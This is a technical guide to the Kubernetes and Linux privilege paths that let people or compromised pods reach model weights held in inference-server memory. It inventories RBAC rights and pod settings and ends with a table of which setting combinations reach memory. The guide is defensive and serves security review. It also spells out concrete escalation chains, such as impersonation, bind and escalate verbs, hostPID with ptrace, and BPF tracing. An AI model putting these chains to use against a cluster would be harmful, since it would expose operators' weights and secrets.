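# Container and Kubernetes privilege paths to inference server memory

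## How a model server runs inside a Kubernetes cluster

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software on a group of machines called a cluster. Its users describe the programs they want, and Kubernetes picks machines, starts the programs there and restarts them when they fail. A model server is one such program. It loads the weights of an AI model, the billions of numbers that training produced, and uses them to answer requests, a process called inference. The weights can stay encrypted in storage and on the network, but an ordinary server needs them unencrypted to compute with them, so its memory holds a usable copy of the model for as long as it runs.

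The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the Kubernetes project, reported in its annual survey of January 2026 that 66% of organisations hosting generative AI models use Kubernetes for inference. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Kubernetes Is Strengthening its Position as the AI Platform of Choice*, still gave that figure as current in mid-November. The figure counts organisations rather than servers or requests, and the foundation's survey probably overrepresents Kubernetes users. Even if the true share is lower, the access rules of a Kubernetes cluster also control access to model weights in a good part of the industry.

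### From manifest to process

Each machine in a cluster is a node, which may be physical or virtual. The control plane, or orchestrator, controls what runs on which node. According to the Kubernetes component overview, the control plane includes an API server that receives instructions, a database (etcd) that stores them, a scheduler, and controllers that act on the database's contents. Every node also runs the kubelet, an agent that makes sure the right containers are running, and the container runtime, the software that starts them.

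To add a model server, an engineer writes a manifest, a text file that specifies the container image (the program packaged with its libraries), the number of GPUs, the storage volume with the encrypted weights, and a service account, which is the identity the server will use with the Kubernetes API. She submits the file to the API server, which authenticates her and checks her permissions under role-based access control (RBAC), which grants verbs on resources, such as "create" on "pods". If she has permission, the API server then applies admission control, where it can accept, change or refuse the object based on its contents, such as a request for direct access to the node's devices.

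Kubernetes stores an accepted object in etcd, and a controller creates a pod from it. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes schedules and consists of one or more containers that always run on the same node. The scheduler looks for pods without a node and assigns this one to a node with enough free GPUs. The kubelet on that node picks up the assignment and passes it to the container runtime, which fetches the image, sets up the container's isolation and starts the model server. The server then runs as an ordinary Linux process, listed in the same node process table as the kubelet.

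Kubernetes applies RBAC and admission control at the API server. The kubelet and the container runtime, which normally run as root on the node, do not check again who requested a pod. Anyone who can create pods can therefore have root-level software start a program on a node, with whatever manifest settings admission control allows. On managed services such as Amazon EKS or Google GKE, the cloud provider operates the control plane, so its staff and systems may be able to do the same.

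### What confines a container

The Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory and hardware, has no single object called a container. What people call a container is a process, or a small group of processes, on which the runtime has placed several restrictions. *Linux for DevOps*, a series of tutorials, sorts them by what each one limits in *Linux for DevOps, Part 7* (2026):

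- Kernel namespaces limit what the process can see. It gets its own list of processes, its own network interfaces and its own view of the file system.
- Control groups (cgroups) limit how much processor time and memory it can use.
- Capabilities are the powers of the root user, cut into separate grants.
- Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel.
- A security module, usually AppArmor or SELinux, limits the files and sockets the process can touch.

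Kernel namespaces are unrelated to Kubernetes namespaces, which are named sections of a cluster that group objects and rights.

These layers protect memory to very different degrees. Cgroups limit resource use and don't affect who can read memory. Seccomp can block the system calls that debuggers use, but Linux also exposes each process's memory as a file, and a filter that blocked opening and reading files would break most programs. Most of the protection therefore comes from kernel namespaces, capabilities and the security module. Runtimes grant only some capabilities by default, according to Kubernetes' *Linux kernel security constraints for Pods and containers*, whereas a privileged container gets all of them and is also exempt from seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux restrictions.

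All of these restrictions are features of the kernel, which all containers on a node normally share. Cloud.ru's *Configuration Suggestions on CCE Container Runtime Security* concludes that namespaces and cgroups do not provide true security isolation, because an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can break out of one container and reach the node and its other containers. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* describes an exception, sandboxed pods, whose containers run inside a very small virtual machine (a micro-VM) or on top of a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program.

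Sandboxes of this kind are still a minority choice, perhaps more so for model servers than for other AI software. *Virtual Machines, Agentic AI and the Mix of Workloads* (Lawson, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 492 practitioners, of whom 20% use micro-VM sandboxing for AI workloads and 12% use confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory to protect it from the host. Respondents planned to raise those shares to 30% and 26% within a year. The report has a foreword by Broadcom, which sells virtual-machine software. Some of the 20% is likely to be isolation for code that AI agents write and run, since the report gives that as a reason for the renewed interest. The Kubernetes project warns that sandboxes may have compatibility problems with GPUs. Without evidence to the contrary, a reviewer should assume that the model server shares its kernel with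 everything else on the node.

### The kernel's rule on reading another process

A process can read another's memory only if the target appears in the reader's own process-ID namespace or in a copy of the process file system (/proc) mounted into the reader's container from outside. The kernel then compares the two processes using an algorithm that the Linux manual page *ptrace(2)* gives in full. The reader passes if its user and group IDs match all of the target's (real, effective and saved), both processes are in the same user namespace, and the reader's capabilities include every capability the target is permitted. A reader that holds the tracing capability, CAP_SYS_PTRACE, in the target's user namespace passes without meeting these conditions. A process can mark itself as not "dumpable", which blocks readers without that capability, and a security module can still deny access to a reader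 that passes every other check.

A pod shares the node's user namespace unless it is configured to have its own, so user 1000 in one container is the same user as user 1000 in another. Two pods built from the same image often have the same IDs and capabilities, and only the process-ID namespace (with the security module, where its policy separates them) keeps one from reading the other's memory. The usual default set of capabilities leaves out the tracing capability. An administrator who adds it to a container for debugging grants it over every process on the node that is visible to the container and shares its user namespace. This does little harm while only the container's own processes are visible to it. If the pod also sets hostPID, the node's processes become visible too, and both halves of the rule are satisfied.

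Some nodes also restrict access through Yama, a security module with a node-wide setting. At the default value of 1, matching IDs are no longer enough, and a reader without the tracing capability must be an ancestor of the target or have its explicit permission. At 2, only readers with the capability are allowed access. At 3, no reader is allowed access, and the setting can't be changed until the node restarts. The manual page warns that, at values 1 and 2, a process that sandboxes itself in a new user namespace weakens Yama's protection, because an outside process with the same user ID as the namespace's creator counts as having every capability inside it.

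### Where the weights are

A typical model server reads the weight files from storage, decrypts them into the node's main memory (host memory), and copies them to the GPUs. It may then release the host copy, but some loading software deliberately keeps part of the model in host memory, and the kernel may keep recently read files cached there. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, notes that the model parameters stay in GPU memory for the lifetime of the process, and that this memory holds plaintext unless the GPU runs in its own confidential mode.

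Someone who reads the host memory of a server that has been running for a week may therefore find only fragments of the model. This gives limited protection, because the loading phase repeats at every restart and many people in a cluster can restart a pod. More importantly, anyone who controls the serving process can use its open connection to the GPU driver to copy the weights back to host memory at any time. They usually also have access to the weight files, and to the decryption key or the credential that fetches it. Someone who can read the process's memory can generally take control of it too, because the kernel uses the same class of check, which *ptrace(2)* calls "attach", for reading a process's memory and for altering it. A review that covers only who can read host memory will miss people who can make the server run code of their choice.

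### An example cluster

The exposure is easier to count in a hypothetical cluster of 20 GPU nodes, 16 of which run one model server each. Each server holds a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes per parameter, or 140 GB.

| Part of the cluster | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| GPU nodes | 20 | 16 run a model server, 4 do not |
| Model servers | 16 | One per node, 140 GB of weights each, all in the Kubernetes namespace "inference" |
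| Cluster administrators | 5 | Hold cluster-admin, the built-in role that permits every action on every resource |
| Developers | 12 | Hold edit, a built-in role that can change most objects in a namespace, for "inference" only |
| Deployment service account | 1 | The identity under which the release pipeline creates and updates the servers |
| Monitoring DaemonSet | 1 | Collects measurements from every node |
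| GPU-support DaemonSets | 3 | Privileged; install and manage GPU drivers and devices |

A DaemonSet runs one copy of a pod on every selected node, here all 20. The monitoring DaemonSet therefore runs 20 pods, and the three GPU-support DaemonSets run 60. All 60 GPU-support pods are privileged, and 48 of them share a node with a model server. This is a small cluster. Vaughan-Nichols puts the conventional design limit of Kubernetes at 5,000 nodes and describes work at AWS to reach 100,000. At 5,000 nodes, the three GPU-support DaemonSets would run 15,000 privileged pods, though a reviewer could still read their three manifests in an afternoon.

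### Four starting positions

A cluster administrator starts with no process on any GPU node and cannot identify the model server's process to the kernel, but can tell the orchestrator to run a pod with any settings on any node and can change the admission rules that would otherwise reject it. Members of the group system:masters have even more power. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that they bypass every RBAC check and that removing their role bindings does not take this power away, so a complete list of bindings to cluster-admin can still omit them.

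The 12 developers and the deployment service account have rights in one namespace. Kubernetes has no built-in concept of a tenant, as Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* explains, and namespaces usually separate teams. Anyone who can create a workload in a namespace can mount the Secrets and storage volumes there and run the workload under any of the namespace's service accounts, so the Kubernetes documentation says that "boundaries within a namespace should be considered weak". In the example, a developer without access to server memory could still create a pod that mounts the volume holding the encrypted weights and, if the key is in a Secret, the key as well. If admission control allows privileged pods, the developer can also get access to a node.

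An attacker who compromises a pod starts with no rights as a user. A flaw in the program or one of its libraries lets the attacker run code in the container, with access to the pod's volumes, network connections and service-account token (if Kubernetes has mounted one, as it does by default). The remaining steps to reach the weights depend on the pod. A compromised model server already holds the weights, so the attacker only has to get them out. Code in a monitoring pod must find a way to name the server's process and then pass the credential check, or else exploit the shared kernel. A GPU-support pod is already privileged, so an attacker there faces very few further barriers. The same Kubernetes guidance recommends running only the DaemonSets that are needed, with the least privilege that works, to limit the damage when an attacker breaks out of a container.

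Root on a node satisfies the kernel's rule for reading another process's memory, because the node's process-ID namespace includes the processes of every container on it and root there holds the tracing capability over all of them. Yama at value 3 or a strict SELinux policy can still block the read, but root can often restart the machine with other settings. Root on one node reaches only one of the 16 model servers, but if all 16 serve the same model, that server holds a complete copy.

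An administrator can use a pod to become root on any node. Root on a node can take the tokens of the pods running there, and some of those tokens may carry rights over the whole cluster. Asad and colleagues list both a Kubernetes administrator with credentials and a compromised node with root access among the insiders who can read data from memory. Their company, Confidential.ai, sells a remedy, but the claim follows from the kernel's rule and the way pods start. In the documentation for its managed service AKS, Microsoft treats the entire cluster, rather than the individual node, as the security domain and advises customers who run hostile tenants side by side to "only trust a hypervisor".

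## Listing who holds rights that lead to the model server

Almost every person, pipeline and pod that acts on a Kubernetes cluster does so through the API server, so an inventory starts with the RBAC rights recorded there. The reviewer first lists the identities with direct rights over the namespace that holds the model server ("inference" in the example). She then adds every identity that can use its rights to gain those of an identity already listed, and repeats this step until it finds no more. This is necessary because an account with no rights in "inference" may be able to get the token of an account that has them. Finally, she finds out which people and systems can use each identity on the list.

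### Getting the weights without reading memory

The list should include everyone who can create a pod in the "inference" namespace, as well as those who can run commands in the server or on its node. The server's manifest names everything needed to load the model: the volume with the encrypted weights, and either the Secret with the decryption key or the service account to which an outside key service will release it. A pod can use any volume, Secret or service account in its namespace, so anyone who can create a pod there can put the same names into a manifest with a different image. The new container then decrypts the weights into its own memory. It never reads another process's memory, so the kernel's rule on such reads doesn't apply.

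The container doesn't need a GPU, since an ordinary processor can decrypt a file. A 10-gigabit connection at full speed carries 140 GB in about two minutes, so the pod could be gone before anyone looks at a list of running pods. The API server's audit log, if the cluster keeps one, would still show who created the pod.

Someone who can only change existing workloads has the same path. A model server usually belongs to a Deployment, an object that holds a template for its pods. If a user changes the image or adds a second container in the template, the cluster replaces the running pods with new ones that receive the same volume and key. Even the right to change a ConfigMap, an object that stores configuration files, may be enough if the server reads its start-up script from one.

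RBAC can't close this path for people who need to create pods, because it doesn't check what they put in the pod definition. *Kubernetes RBAC*, by the security consultancy Schutzwerk, explains this limit, and *KubeFence* (2025) makes a similar point about risky settings in general. Admission control has to do the check instead, for example with a rule that only approved images may use the weights volume, the key's Secret or the server's service account.

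*KubeKeeper*, by Rostamipoor, Sadeghi and Polychronakis, presents a check of this kind for Secrets. The tool encrypts each Secret with a separate key and gives that key only to pods that were explicitly authorised when someone deployed or updated the Secret. Any other pod in the namespace can still mount the Secret but gets only the encrypted version. The threat model excludes people who can change RBAC policy, so the tool protects against developers and pipelines rather than administrators. An outside key service protects less than it seems to if it releases the key to any pod with the right service-account token.

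### Direct rights and the default roles

RBAC stores a set of permissions as a Role, which belongs to one namespace, or as a ClusterRole, which does not. A RoleBinding grants either kind to users, groups or service accounts within one namespace, and a ClusterRoleBinding grants a ClusterRole across the whole cluster. The reviewer therefore reads all RoleBindings in the "inference" namespace and all ClusterRoleBindings, and checks the role that each one grants. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, permissions only add up, because RBAC has no "deny" rules, so one careless binding is enough to give someone access.

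The rights to look for are:

- "create", "update" or "patch" on pods and on the objects that manage them: Deployments, StatefulSets, DaemonSets, ReplicaSets, Jobs and CronJobs
- "get", "list" or "watch" on Secrets, since a list response includes the contents of every Secret in it
- "create" on serviceaccounts/token, which issues a token for an existing service account
- access to pods/exec or to ephemeral containers, which let a user run programs inside a running pod.

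A role can limit some rights to objects with particular names, but not the right to create a pod, because the new pod's name may not be available to the API server when it checks permissions. A wildcard (*) in a role covers every present and future resource type in the API groups it applies to.

Kubernetes 1.37, released in August 2026, shows why wildcards matter. It introduces PodCheckpoint, an object that makes the kubelet save a running pod's state, including its memory, to the node's disk. *KEP-5823* (2026), the Kubernetes proposal behind it, lists faster starts for LLM inference servers among its main uses. It also acknowledges that regular users could capture a process's full memory, including secrets, whereas the existing checkpoint feature requires privileged access to the kubelet. Jimenez Cerrada (2026), in *Kubernetes 1.37*, lists the feature as alpha and off by default. The alpha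 version does not cover GPUs or their memory, so it may not yet work on a typical model server. Where it does work, the checkpoint file could contain the decryption key and any part of the model still in host memory. To read that data, the user who created the checkpoint would still need access to the node's disk, or would have to restore the pod and run commands in the copy.

A binding to a group can grant rights to many identities without listing them. A binding to system:serviceaccounts:inference covers every service account in the inference namespace, and therefore every pod there. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* warns that on GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service, the group system:authenticated includes anyone with a Google account. It says that a correctly configured cluster has only three ClusterRoleBindings to system:authenticated, system:unauthenticated or system:anonymous,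 and no RoleBindings to any of them.

RBAC may not be the only system that grants rights. If the API server also runs an older attribute-based policy, a request succeeds when either system allows it. A managed service may also accept rights from the cloud provider's own access system. The command "kubectl auth can-i" checks with the API server whether an identity may perform an action. The result takes all of these systems into account but covers only the identity and namespace checked.

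Most people get their rights from four built-in roles:

| Built-in role | Create and change workloads | Read Secrets | Change roles and bindings | Change the namespace object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cluster-admin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| admin | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to its own rights | No |
| edit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| view | No | No | No | No |

Jimenez Cerrada describes 19 security-related changes in Kubernetes 1.37, none of which alters these roles. Edit is enough to get the weights. Someone with admin can also grant edit to others in the namespace, so the number of people who can reach the weights can grow without a cluster administrator's involvement. Cluster-admin is a ClusterRole like the others, and a RoleBinding can limit it to one namespace, where it includes control over the namespace object itself.

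The live roles can be broader than this table. Any ClusterRole with an aggregation label adds its rules to admin, edit or view, and add-ons commonly use this to let developers manage the add-on's own objects. Permissions removed from a built-in role usually come back, because the API server restores missing defaults each time it starts, unless an administrator has turned this off for the role. An organisation that wants developers to have less than edit should write its own role.

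### Rights that lead to other rights

Someone who can create pods may also gain rights outside the namespace, because they choose which service account each pod uses. If someone once installed an add-on in "inference" whose service account can read Secrets in every namespace, all 12 developers effectively have that right too. Someone who can read Secrets may also be able to act as a service account, since some Secrets hold service-account tokens. Current versions of Kubernetes no longer create such Secrets automatically, but old ones can survive upgrades and some tools still create them.

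Kubernetes normally stops people from granting permissions they don't have. A user can write a role only if she already holds every permission in it, at the same scope, and can bind a role only on the same condition. The verb "escalate" removes the limit on writing roles, and "bind" removes the limit on binding them. Someone who can create ClusterRoleBindings and has "bind" on cluster-admin can make herself a cluster administrator by creating one binding. If she can create only RoleBindings in the "inference" namespace, she gets cluster-admin's permissions within that namespace, which is enough to reach the weights.

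The verb "impersonate" lets a user send a request as another identity. The API server authenticates the sender, checks that the sender may impersonate that identity, and then treats the request as the other identity's. The request can also name groups, so an unrestricted grant includes system:masters. The Kubernetes project suggests that administrators use a low-privilege account with impersonation rights to avoid accidental changes. This is sensible, but such an account still counts as an administrator in the inventory.

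Kubernetes 1.36 turned on a narrower form of impersonation by default, as a beta feature. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* explains that this form requires one permission to take on an identity and another to perform particular actions with it, such as listing pods in one namespace. Older "impersonate" grants keep their full effect, because the API server falls back on them when the narrower check fails. A reviewer therefore has to search for both forms, and adding a narrow grant doesn't restrict an account that still holds the old one.

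A user who can both create and approve certificate signing requests for the signer that issues API client certificates can also get a certificate in almost any name, including that of a Kubernetes system component, and authenticate to the API server under that name. The API server does not check revocation lists, so the certificate works until it expires, even if the user loses the approval right before then.

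The right to create PersistentVolumes, the cluster-wide objects that describe storage, gives access to the node's file system through volumes of the hostPath type. A pod that claims such a volume may be able to read other containers' data and the kubelet's credentials. The pod's manifest contains only an ordinary storage claim, so a rule that searches manifests for hostPath misses it. The right to change Node objects helps an attacker who already controls one node, because marking the other nodes as unavailable forces the scheduler to place pods on the compromised node. Access to nodes/proxy, which reaches the kubelet directly, is "effectively a node-level superuser capability" (Kubernetes, 2026).

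The last group of rights lets holders weaken admission control. Many clusters enforce their rules through admission webhooks, outside programs that the API server consults about new objects. Anyone who controls the webhook configuration can read any object on its way into the cluster, and can alter it if the webhook is allowed to change objects. They could then add a container to a legitimate release of the model server. They can also delete the configuration, which removes the rule the webhook enforced.

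Labels on the namespace object are just as sensitive, since they set how strictly Kubernetes' built-in check restricts pod settings. A RoleBinding that grants cluster-admin only in the "inference" namespace still includes the right to change that namespace's labels, so its holder may be able to admit privileged pods and reach the nodes. Kubernetes 1.37 offers a partial remedy in beta by letting operators keep admission configuration in files that the API server loads. API rights alone shouldn't be enough to change those files, though on a managed service the provider normally controls them.

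### The people and systems behind each identity

Kubernetes has no central directory of identities, as Palo Alto Networks' *Turning Kubernetes Last Access to Kubernetes Least Access Using KIEMPossible* (2025) notes. User and group names are strings from the login system, so a binding to a group called "ml-platform" doesn't show its current members. The reviewer needs the membership list from the company's identity provider, along with the names of the people who can change it. She should also delete bindings for people who have left, because anyone who can create an account under a deleted user's name inherits that user's rights.

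The list should also include anyone who can read etcd backups. Rostamipoor and colleagues point out that Kubernetes stores Secrets in etcd unencrypted by default. Anyone who can read the database or a copy of it can therefore read a decryption key stored there, even without any RBAC rights.

The release pipeline takes more work to trace than the other identities because people can use its rights without appearing in an RBAC binding. Its service account must be able to create or update workloads in "inference" to deploy new code to the model server, and that right is enough to reach the weights. Anyone who can merge a manifest, edit the pipeline's scripts, administer the build system or replace an image that the server pulls can use it. If 30 engineers can merge changes without a second person's approval, all 30 have a path to the weights through this one account.

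The pipeline already has the equivalent of an administrator's access to the weights. It has equivalent access to the whole cluster if admission control accepts privileged pods from it, if it can deploy to a namespace with a powerful service account, or if its own role covers the cluster. The last case can easily arise by accident because many add-ons come with their own ClusterRoles, and the pipeline can install such a role only if it holds every permission in it or has the "escalate" verb. A pipeline that installs arbitrary add-ons therefore tends to end up with cluster-admin. Google Cloud advises against letting service accounts create or change RBAC objects at all. A separate pipeline for add-ons, controlled by fewer people, would make this advice easier to follow.

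### Excessive permissions in third-party applications

Installed software brings its own service accounts, usually with the permissions its developers chose. In *Take Over the Whole Cluster*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked what an attacker who controls one node could do with the tokens of the pods on it. They scanned all 153 projects on the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's lists and found potential risks in 51. They also found vulnerable applications in the managed services of all four cloud providers they examined: three each at Google and Amazon, two at Microsoft and nine at Alibaba. The work led to eight entries in the public CVE register of vulnerabilities.

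The main example is KubeVirt, which manages virtual machines inside a cluster. It ran a DaemonSet that could modify every Node object, and a separate component that could list the Secrets of all namespaces, although it needed only a few from its own namespace. An attacker on one node could use the DaemonSet's rights to force the other component onto that node, take its token, and read every Secret in the cluster. If those Secrets included an administrator's token, the attacker could control the whole cluster.

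A similar chain existed in a commercial product, Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE). Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, showed that an attacker who could run code in GKE's logging agent could take complete control of a cluster that also had Google's service mesh installed. Google fixed both configuration issues in December 2023.

Yang and colleagues' figures are three years old and assume an attacker who has already escaped from a container. *EPScan* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) assumes only one compromised pod. It analyses the programs in each pod to find which permissions they use, compares these with the permissions that the configuration requests, and reports the surplus that an attacker could exploit. It found such permissions in 106 pods belonging to 50 (46%) of 108 third-party applications from the foundation's projects. Its precision was 94.6%, so roughly one report in 20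 was a false alarm.

Rostamipoor and colleagues had the largest sample, 498 applications, but looked only at permissions that lead to Secrets. Their tool scanned configuration files and flagged 202 applications (41%). It counted 1,866 permissions that give direct access to Secrets and 3,068 that give indirect access by controlling workloads. The scan can't determine which permissions a program needs, so some of these are probably necessary. Necessary permissions still belong in the inventory, but the remedy is to isolate the application rather than remove permissions from its role.

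The three shares, 33%, 46% and 41%, come from different samples and use different definitions, so they don't show a trend. They do suggest that a reviewer should expect to find excessive rights. If each of the four DaemonSets in the example came from a separate application and these rates applied, one or two would have such rights. *KubeCap* (2026) is more recent, but it covers excessive Linux capabilities in Kubernetes projects rather than RBAC rights.

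### What permission-graph tools find and miss

Permission-graph tools automate the repeated search for indirect rights. They read the roles, bindings and pods from the API server, draw an arrow from each identity to whatever it can control, and look for chains that end at a chosen target. They are good at finding combinations like the one in KubeVirt, where neither role looks alarming on its own. They also take little effort to rerun after every change.

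A graph built only from RBAC objects shows some paths that don't exist. It may connect every developer to every node through a privileged pod that admission control would reject. It also doesn't separate rights that people need from rights they don't. Palo Alto Networks' KIEMPossible tool helps by checking when an identity last used its access. A right that nobody has used for a year is a good candidate for removal, unless it is kept for emergencies.

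The paths that a graph misses are more serious. Some run through systems outside the cluster, such as the code repository and the identity provider. Others run through operators, which are programs that manage an application on users' behalf and often have rights in many namespaces. A user creates an object that describes what she wants, and the operator acts on it with its own permissions. In *Breaking the Bulkhead*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that some operators let this object refer to a Secret in another namespace. The API server allows the user's request because she may create the object in her own namespace, and the operator then fetches a Secret that she has no right to read.

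Chen and colleagues examined 2,268 operators and classed over 14% as potentially vulnerable. Developers had confirmed seven cases when the paper was submitted, so it is safer to treat the 14% as operators that need checking than as proven attacks. In the example cluster, a flaw of this kind could give the decryption key to someone with no rights in the "inference" namespace. For each operator whose service account can read Secrets in that namespace, the reviewer should check whether the objects it accepts have a field that names another namespace.

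### The 18 identities in the example

The 5 cluster administrators, 12 developers and 1 deployment service account make 18 identities with a path to the weights. This count assumes that the service accounts of the four DaemonSets can't read Secrets, create workloads or do anything else described above. Each one that can would add to the count, as would a vulnerable operator. The count leaves out the control plane's controllers, which also create pods, because the cluster can't run without them.

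| Identities | Number | Change that removes the path | Cost in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 12 | Replace edit with view, and release through a reviewed pipeline | No direct fixes or restarts during an outage |
| Administrators who mainly support other teams | 3 | Replace cluster-admin with a role for those teams' namespaces | A role to maintain, and fewer people on call for the whole cluster |
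| Remaining administrators | 2 | None within RBAC | None |
| Deployment service account | 1 | None while it deploys the server, though admission rules can narrow the path | A rule change for each new type of image or volume |

Moving the 12 developers to the view role removes the most identities from the list for the least effort. They can still see the server's status and logs, but can no longer restart it or change it directly. Those who need to experiment can keep the edit role in a separate namespace with a test model and no production key. If one developer at a time gets edit rights while on call, 7 of the 18 identities have a path to the model server at any moment.

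Reducing the number of administrators is harder. RBAC has no deny rules, so nobody can write a role that means "cluster-admin, except in inference". The three administrators who lose cluster-admin would need a role that lists what they may do, with a binding in each namespace they support. They would also have to give up creating PersistentVolumes, changing Nodes and webhooks, and approving certificates, which is a large part of many administrators' work. With two full administrators left, if one is ill, the other is on call the whole time. A company that can't accept this might keep all five but require a second person's approval each time someone uses the cluster-admin credential.

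With both changes, and nobody holding temporary rights, 3 identities remain: two administrators and the deployment account. The account can lose its right to create workloads and keep only the right to update the model servers' existing Deployments, by name. It can then no longer create a pod directly, but it can still point a Deployment to a different image, so admission control has to check that the image comes from the approved build system and that the manifest contains no unexpected containers.

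The drop from 18 to 3 also depends on who controls the pipeline. If each developer can merge a change to the server's code or manifest alone, all 12 still have a path to the server and have lost only the convenience of direct access. Requiring a second reviewer for every change stops any developer from using that path alone, but it slows emergency releases. The rule should also cover the pipeline's own configuration, since anyone who can edit it can turn off the review.

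## Checking pod settings that remove container isolation

Someone who can create pods can reach only what the manifest's settings allow the new container to reach. By default, a container on the same node as the model server can't see the server's process. Some settings make the process visible, some supply the credentials for reading it, and others give so much control of the node that the kernel's rule no longer protects anything. A setting that is harmless alone may expose the weights when combined with another, so a reviewer has to check combinations.

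### Privileged and hostPID

A container set to "privileged: true" keeps most of its kernel namespaces separate from its node's, although many guides say the setting removes all isolation. Helton, in *Kubernetes Privileged Containers and Namespaces*, compared the namespaces of a privileged container with those of its node. The container shared only the user namespace, as ordinary containers do, and had its own process-ID, mount, network and IPC namespaces (IPC, or inter-process communication, covers shared memory and message queues). Other pods' processes therefore aren't visible from a privileged container unless its pod also sets hostPID.

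A privileged container can open the node's disks and read every other pod's files there. It can also load a module into the shared kernel, unless the node accepts only signed modules, and code in the kernel can read all memory. A reviewer should therefore treat a privileged container as having root access to the node. Few programs need all of this access, and most can run with one added capability or one device instead.

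The hostPID setting places the container in the node's process-ID namespace, which makes the model server's process visible but grants no capabilities. A container that runs as a different user from the server and lacks the tracing capability can read the server's name and command line but not its memory. Elastic's *Kubernetes Pod Created With HostPID* (2022), a rule for detecting such pods, rates them as a medium risk and describes escalation when hostPID is paired with tracing or a privileged container.

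Elastic's description leaves out a third case, in which both processes run as the same user. Many container images run as root by default, so a monitoring agent and a model server may both be root with the same default capabilities. If the agent also has hostPID, the kernel lets it read the server's memory where Yama is absent or set to 0, as on some Linux distributions. Setting Yama to 1 blocks this, but Yama restricts only the "attach" class of operations. *ptrace(2)* puts reading a process's environment variables, which may include the decryption key, in a less restricted class that Yama doesn't cover. Following the /proc link to the server's file system is also in that class.

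AppArmor may not prevent this either, because the default profile of containerd, a common container runtime, allows tracing between containers that share the profile. SELinux normally separates containers by label, but some runtimes turn this separation off for pods that set hostPID or hostIPC. The easiest protection is to run the model server under a user ID that no other workload on the node uses, so that the user IDs don't match when they are compared.

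### Added capabilities and missing filters

Without hostPID, the tracing capability (CAP_SYS_PTRACE) reaches only the container's own processes.

CAP_SYS_ADMIN is harder to judge because it covers dozens of unrelated operations, including mounting file systems and joining other namespaces. Device limits and the default AppArmor profile still block some of these operations, but attackers have found several routes from this capability to root on the node, so a reviewer should treat the two as equivalent. The same applies to CAP_SYS_MODULE, which lets a container load kernel modules. CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH lets a container bypass permission checks on reading files and open files outside its own file system.

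Monitoring agents increasingly request CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON. Together, these capabilities let a container load tracing programs into the kernel, and those programs can read the memory of any process that triggers them. This doesn't require hostPID. An agent with both capabilities can probably read the model server's memory, even though its manifest looks much less alarming than a privileged container's.

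Running a container without seccomp or AppArmor (the "Unconfined" setting) grants it no new rights, and user IDs, capabilities and the process list still protect other pods. But kernel flaws become easier to exploit, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN becomes more dangerous because AppArmor no longer blocks mounts. Searching manifests for "Unconfined" misses pods with no seccomp setting, which also run without seccomp filtering unless the operator has configured the kubelet to apply a default profile.

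### Read-only and writable hostPath mounts

A hostPath volume gives a container part of the node's file system. File permissions there treat root in the container as root on the node, even if the pod has its own user namespace. What it can then do depends on the directory:

| Directory on the node | What a read-only mount exposes | What write access adds |
|---|---|---|
| / (the whole file system) | Everything below | Control of the node |
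| /proc | The node's processes, as with hostPID | Kernel settings that can lead to root |
| /var/lib/kubelet | Secrets, tokens and volumes of the pods on the node, and usually the kubelet's own credentials | The power to change them |
| /etc/kubernetes | Configuration and sometimes cluster credentials | Static pods, which the kubelet starts without RBAC or admission checks |
| /var/lib/containerd | Container images and file systems | The power to change programs before they run |
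| /run/containerd | Control of every container on the node, through the runtime's socket | Little more |
| /var/lib/systemd/coredump | Memory contents of crashed processes | Little more |

A read-only mount stops a container from changing files, but the container can still connect to a socket and send commands. A read-only mount of the runtime's socket therefore gives it full control of the node's containers. Read-only status also doesn't extend to other file systems mounted below the chosen directory unless the "recursiveReadOnly" setting is enabled.

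Some of these files contain data from the server's memory. A crashed server can leave a core dump that includes parts of the model. Many servers also use a memory-backed volume to share data between their own processes. This volume appears under /var/lib/kubelet, and a pod that mounts that directory may be able to read it.

Model servers often use hostPath to cache weights on the node's fast disks. If the cache is unencrypted, any other pod that mounts the same directory can read the weights without accessing the server's memory. An administrator can instead create a local PersistentVolume for the cache, so that the server's manifest doesn't need hostPath.

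### hostIPC and shareProcessNamespace

A pod with hostIPC can use the node's shared memory segments and those of every other pod with the same setting. Ordinary pods have their own IPC namespace, so the model server is at risk only if it also uses hostIPC. Some servers do because they split a model across several GPUs, which usually requires several processes that exchange data through shared memory. Docker's default limit of 64 MB of shared memory is too small for this, so instructions for running such servers under Docker often recommend the host's IPC namespace. On Kubernetes, a memory-backed volume mounted at /dev/shm can provide the shared memory instead, and it stays private to the pod unless another pod mounts the kubelet's directory from the node.

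Servers that use high-speed networking between nodes may request CAP_IPC_LOCK, which lets a process lock large amounts of memory so that it isn't swapped to disk. Despite its name, this capability doesn't give access to other processes' memory. An operator can often avoid granting it by raising the runtime's limit on locked memory.

The shareProcessNamespace setting lets all containers in one pod see each other's processes. It doesn't affect other pods, and Kubernetes' *KEP-495*, the proposal that introduced it, does not allow it together with hostPID. The risk is from helper containers in the server's own pod, such as a log collector. Kubernetes' *Share Process Namespace between Containers in a Pod* warns that files then become visible through /proc and that only ordinary Unix permissions protect passwords in environment variables. The page's example also gives the helper the tracing capability.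 An engineer who copied that example into a model server's manifest would give the log collector access to the weights.

### What each combination reaches

The table below applies to a pod on the same node as the model server when neither pod has its own user namespace and no strict SELinux policy separates them.

| Settings of the other pod | What it reaches | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfined seccomp and AppArmor | Neither memory nor files | Kernel flaws become easier to exploit |
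| hostPID, different user from the server | Neither | The process is visible, but the credential check fails |
| hostPID, same user and capabilities | Files, and memory if Yama is off or at 0 | The credential check succeeds |
| CAP_SYS_PTRACE without hostPID | Neither | The process is not visible |
| hostPID and CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Memory | Only Yama at 3 still blocks the read |
| CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON | Memory | Tracing programs run inside the kernel |
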